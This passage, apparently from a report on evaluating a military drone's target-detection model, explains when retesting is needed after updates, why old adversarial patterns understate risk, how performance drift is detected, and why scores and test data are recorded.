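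A full retest after every update would be impractical. If each retest takes 30 sorties to cover 600 targets, a detector updated monthly would need 360 sorties a year to test one attack. Some changes need much less testing. If engineers change only the decision threshold, testers can recalculate the error rates from old trials, provided they kept confidence scores for every object, not just those the detector reported. After retraining, they can run the old and new versions on the same images and compare the two results for each image.

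Old attacks are a poor test of a new version of a model. A pattern designed to fool version 1 may fail against version 2, and the team could mistake this for better protection. The enemy can design a new pattern, so the testers have to search for new attacks too. They also need to recheck both average and worst-case performance, because training methods that improve one can lower the other.

A score can become outdated even if the model is not updated. The February 2025 guidebook uses the term "drift" for a loss of performance when a model meets a new mission, a changed environment or an enemy who has adapted. Engineers usually look for drift by comparing recent sensor data with the training data, which requires the drone to record its inputs. This comparison would probably show a move from desert to forest, but it might not show a single painted roof among thousands of normal ones.

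The team should therefore record the model version, test conditions and date with each score, and list the changes that would require a new score. For the drone, these could include retraining, a new camera, a move to different terrain, a change in the number of targets the mission needs, or reports of a new enemy pattern. The guidebook advises keeping test data from the system's whole history, which would let testers see how much error rates changed after past updates. This depends on reliable access. GAO found that a 2025 stoppage on a support contract disrupted the test office's access to test data for about two months.
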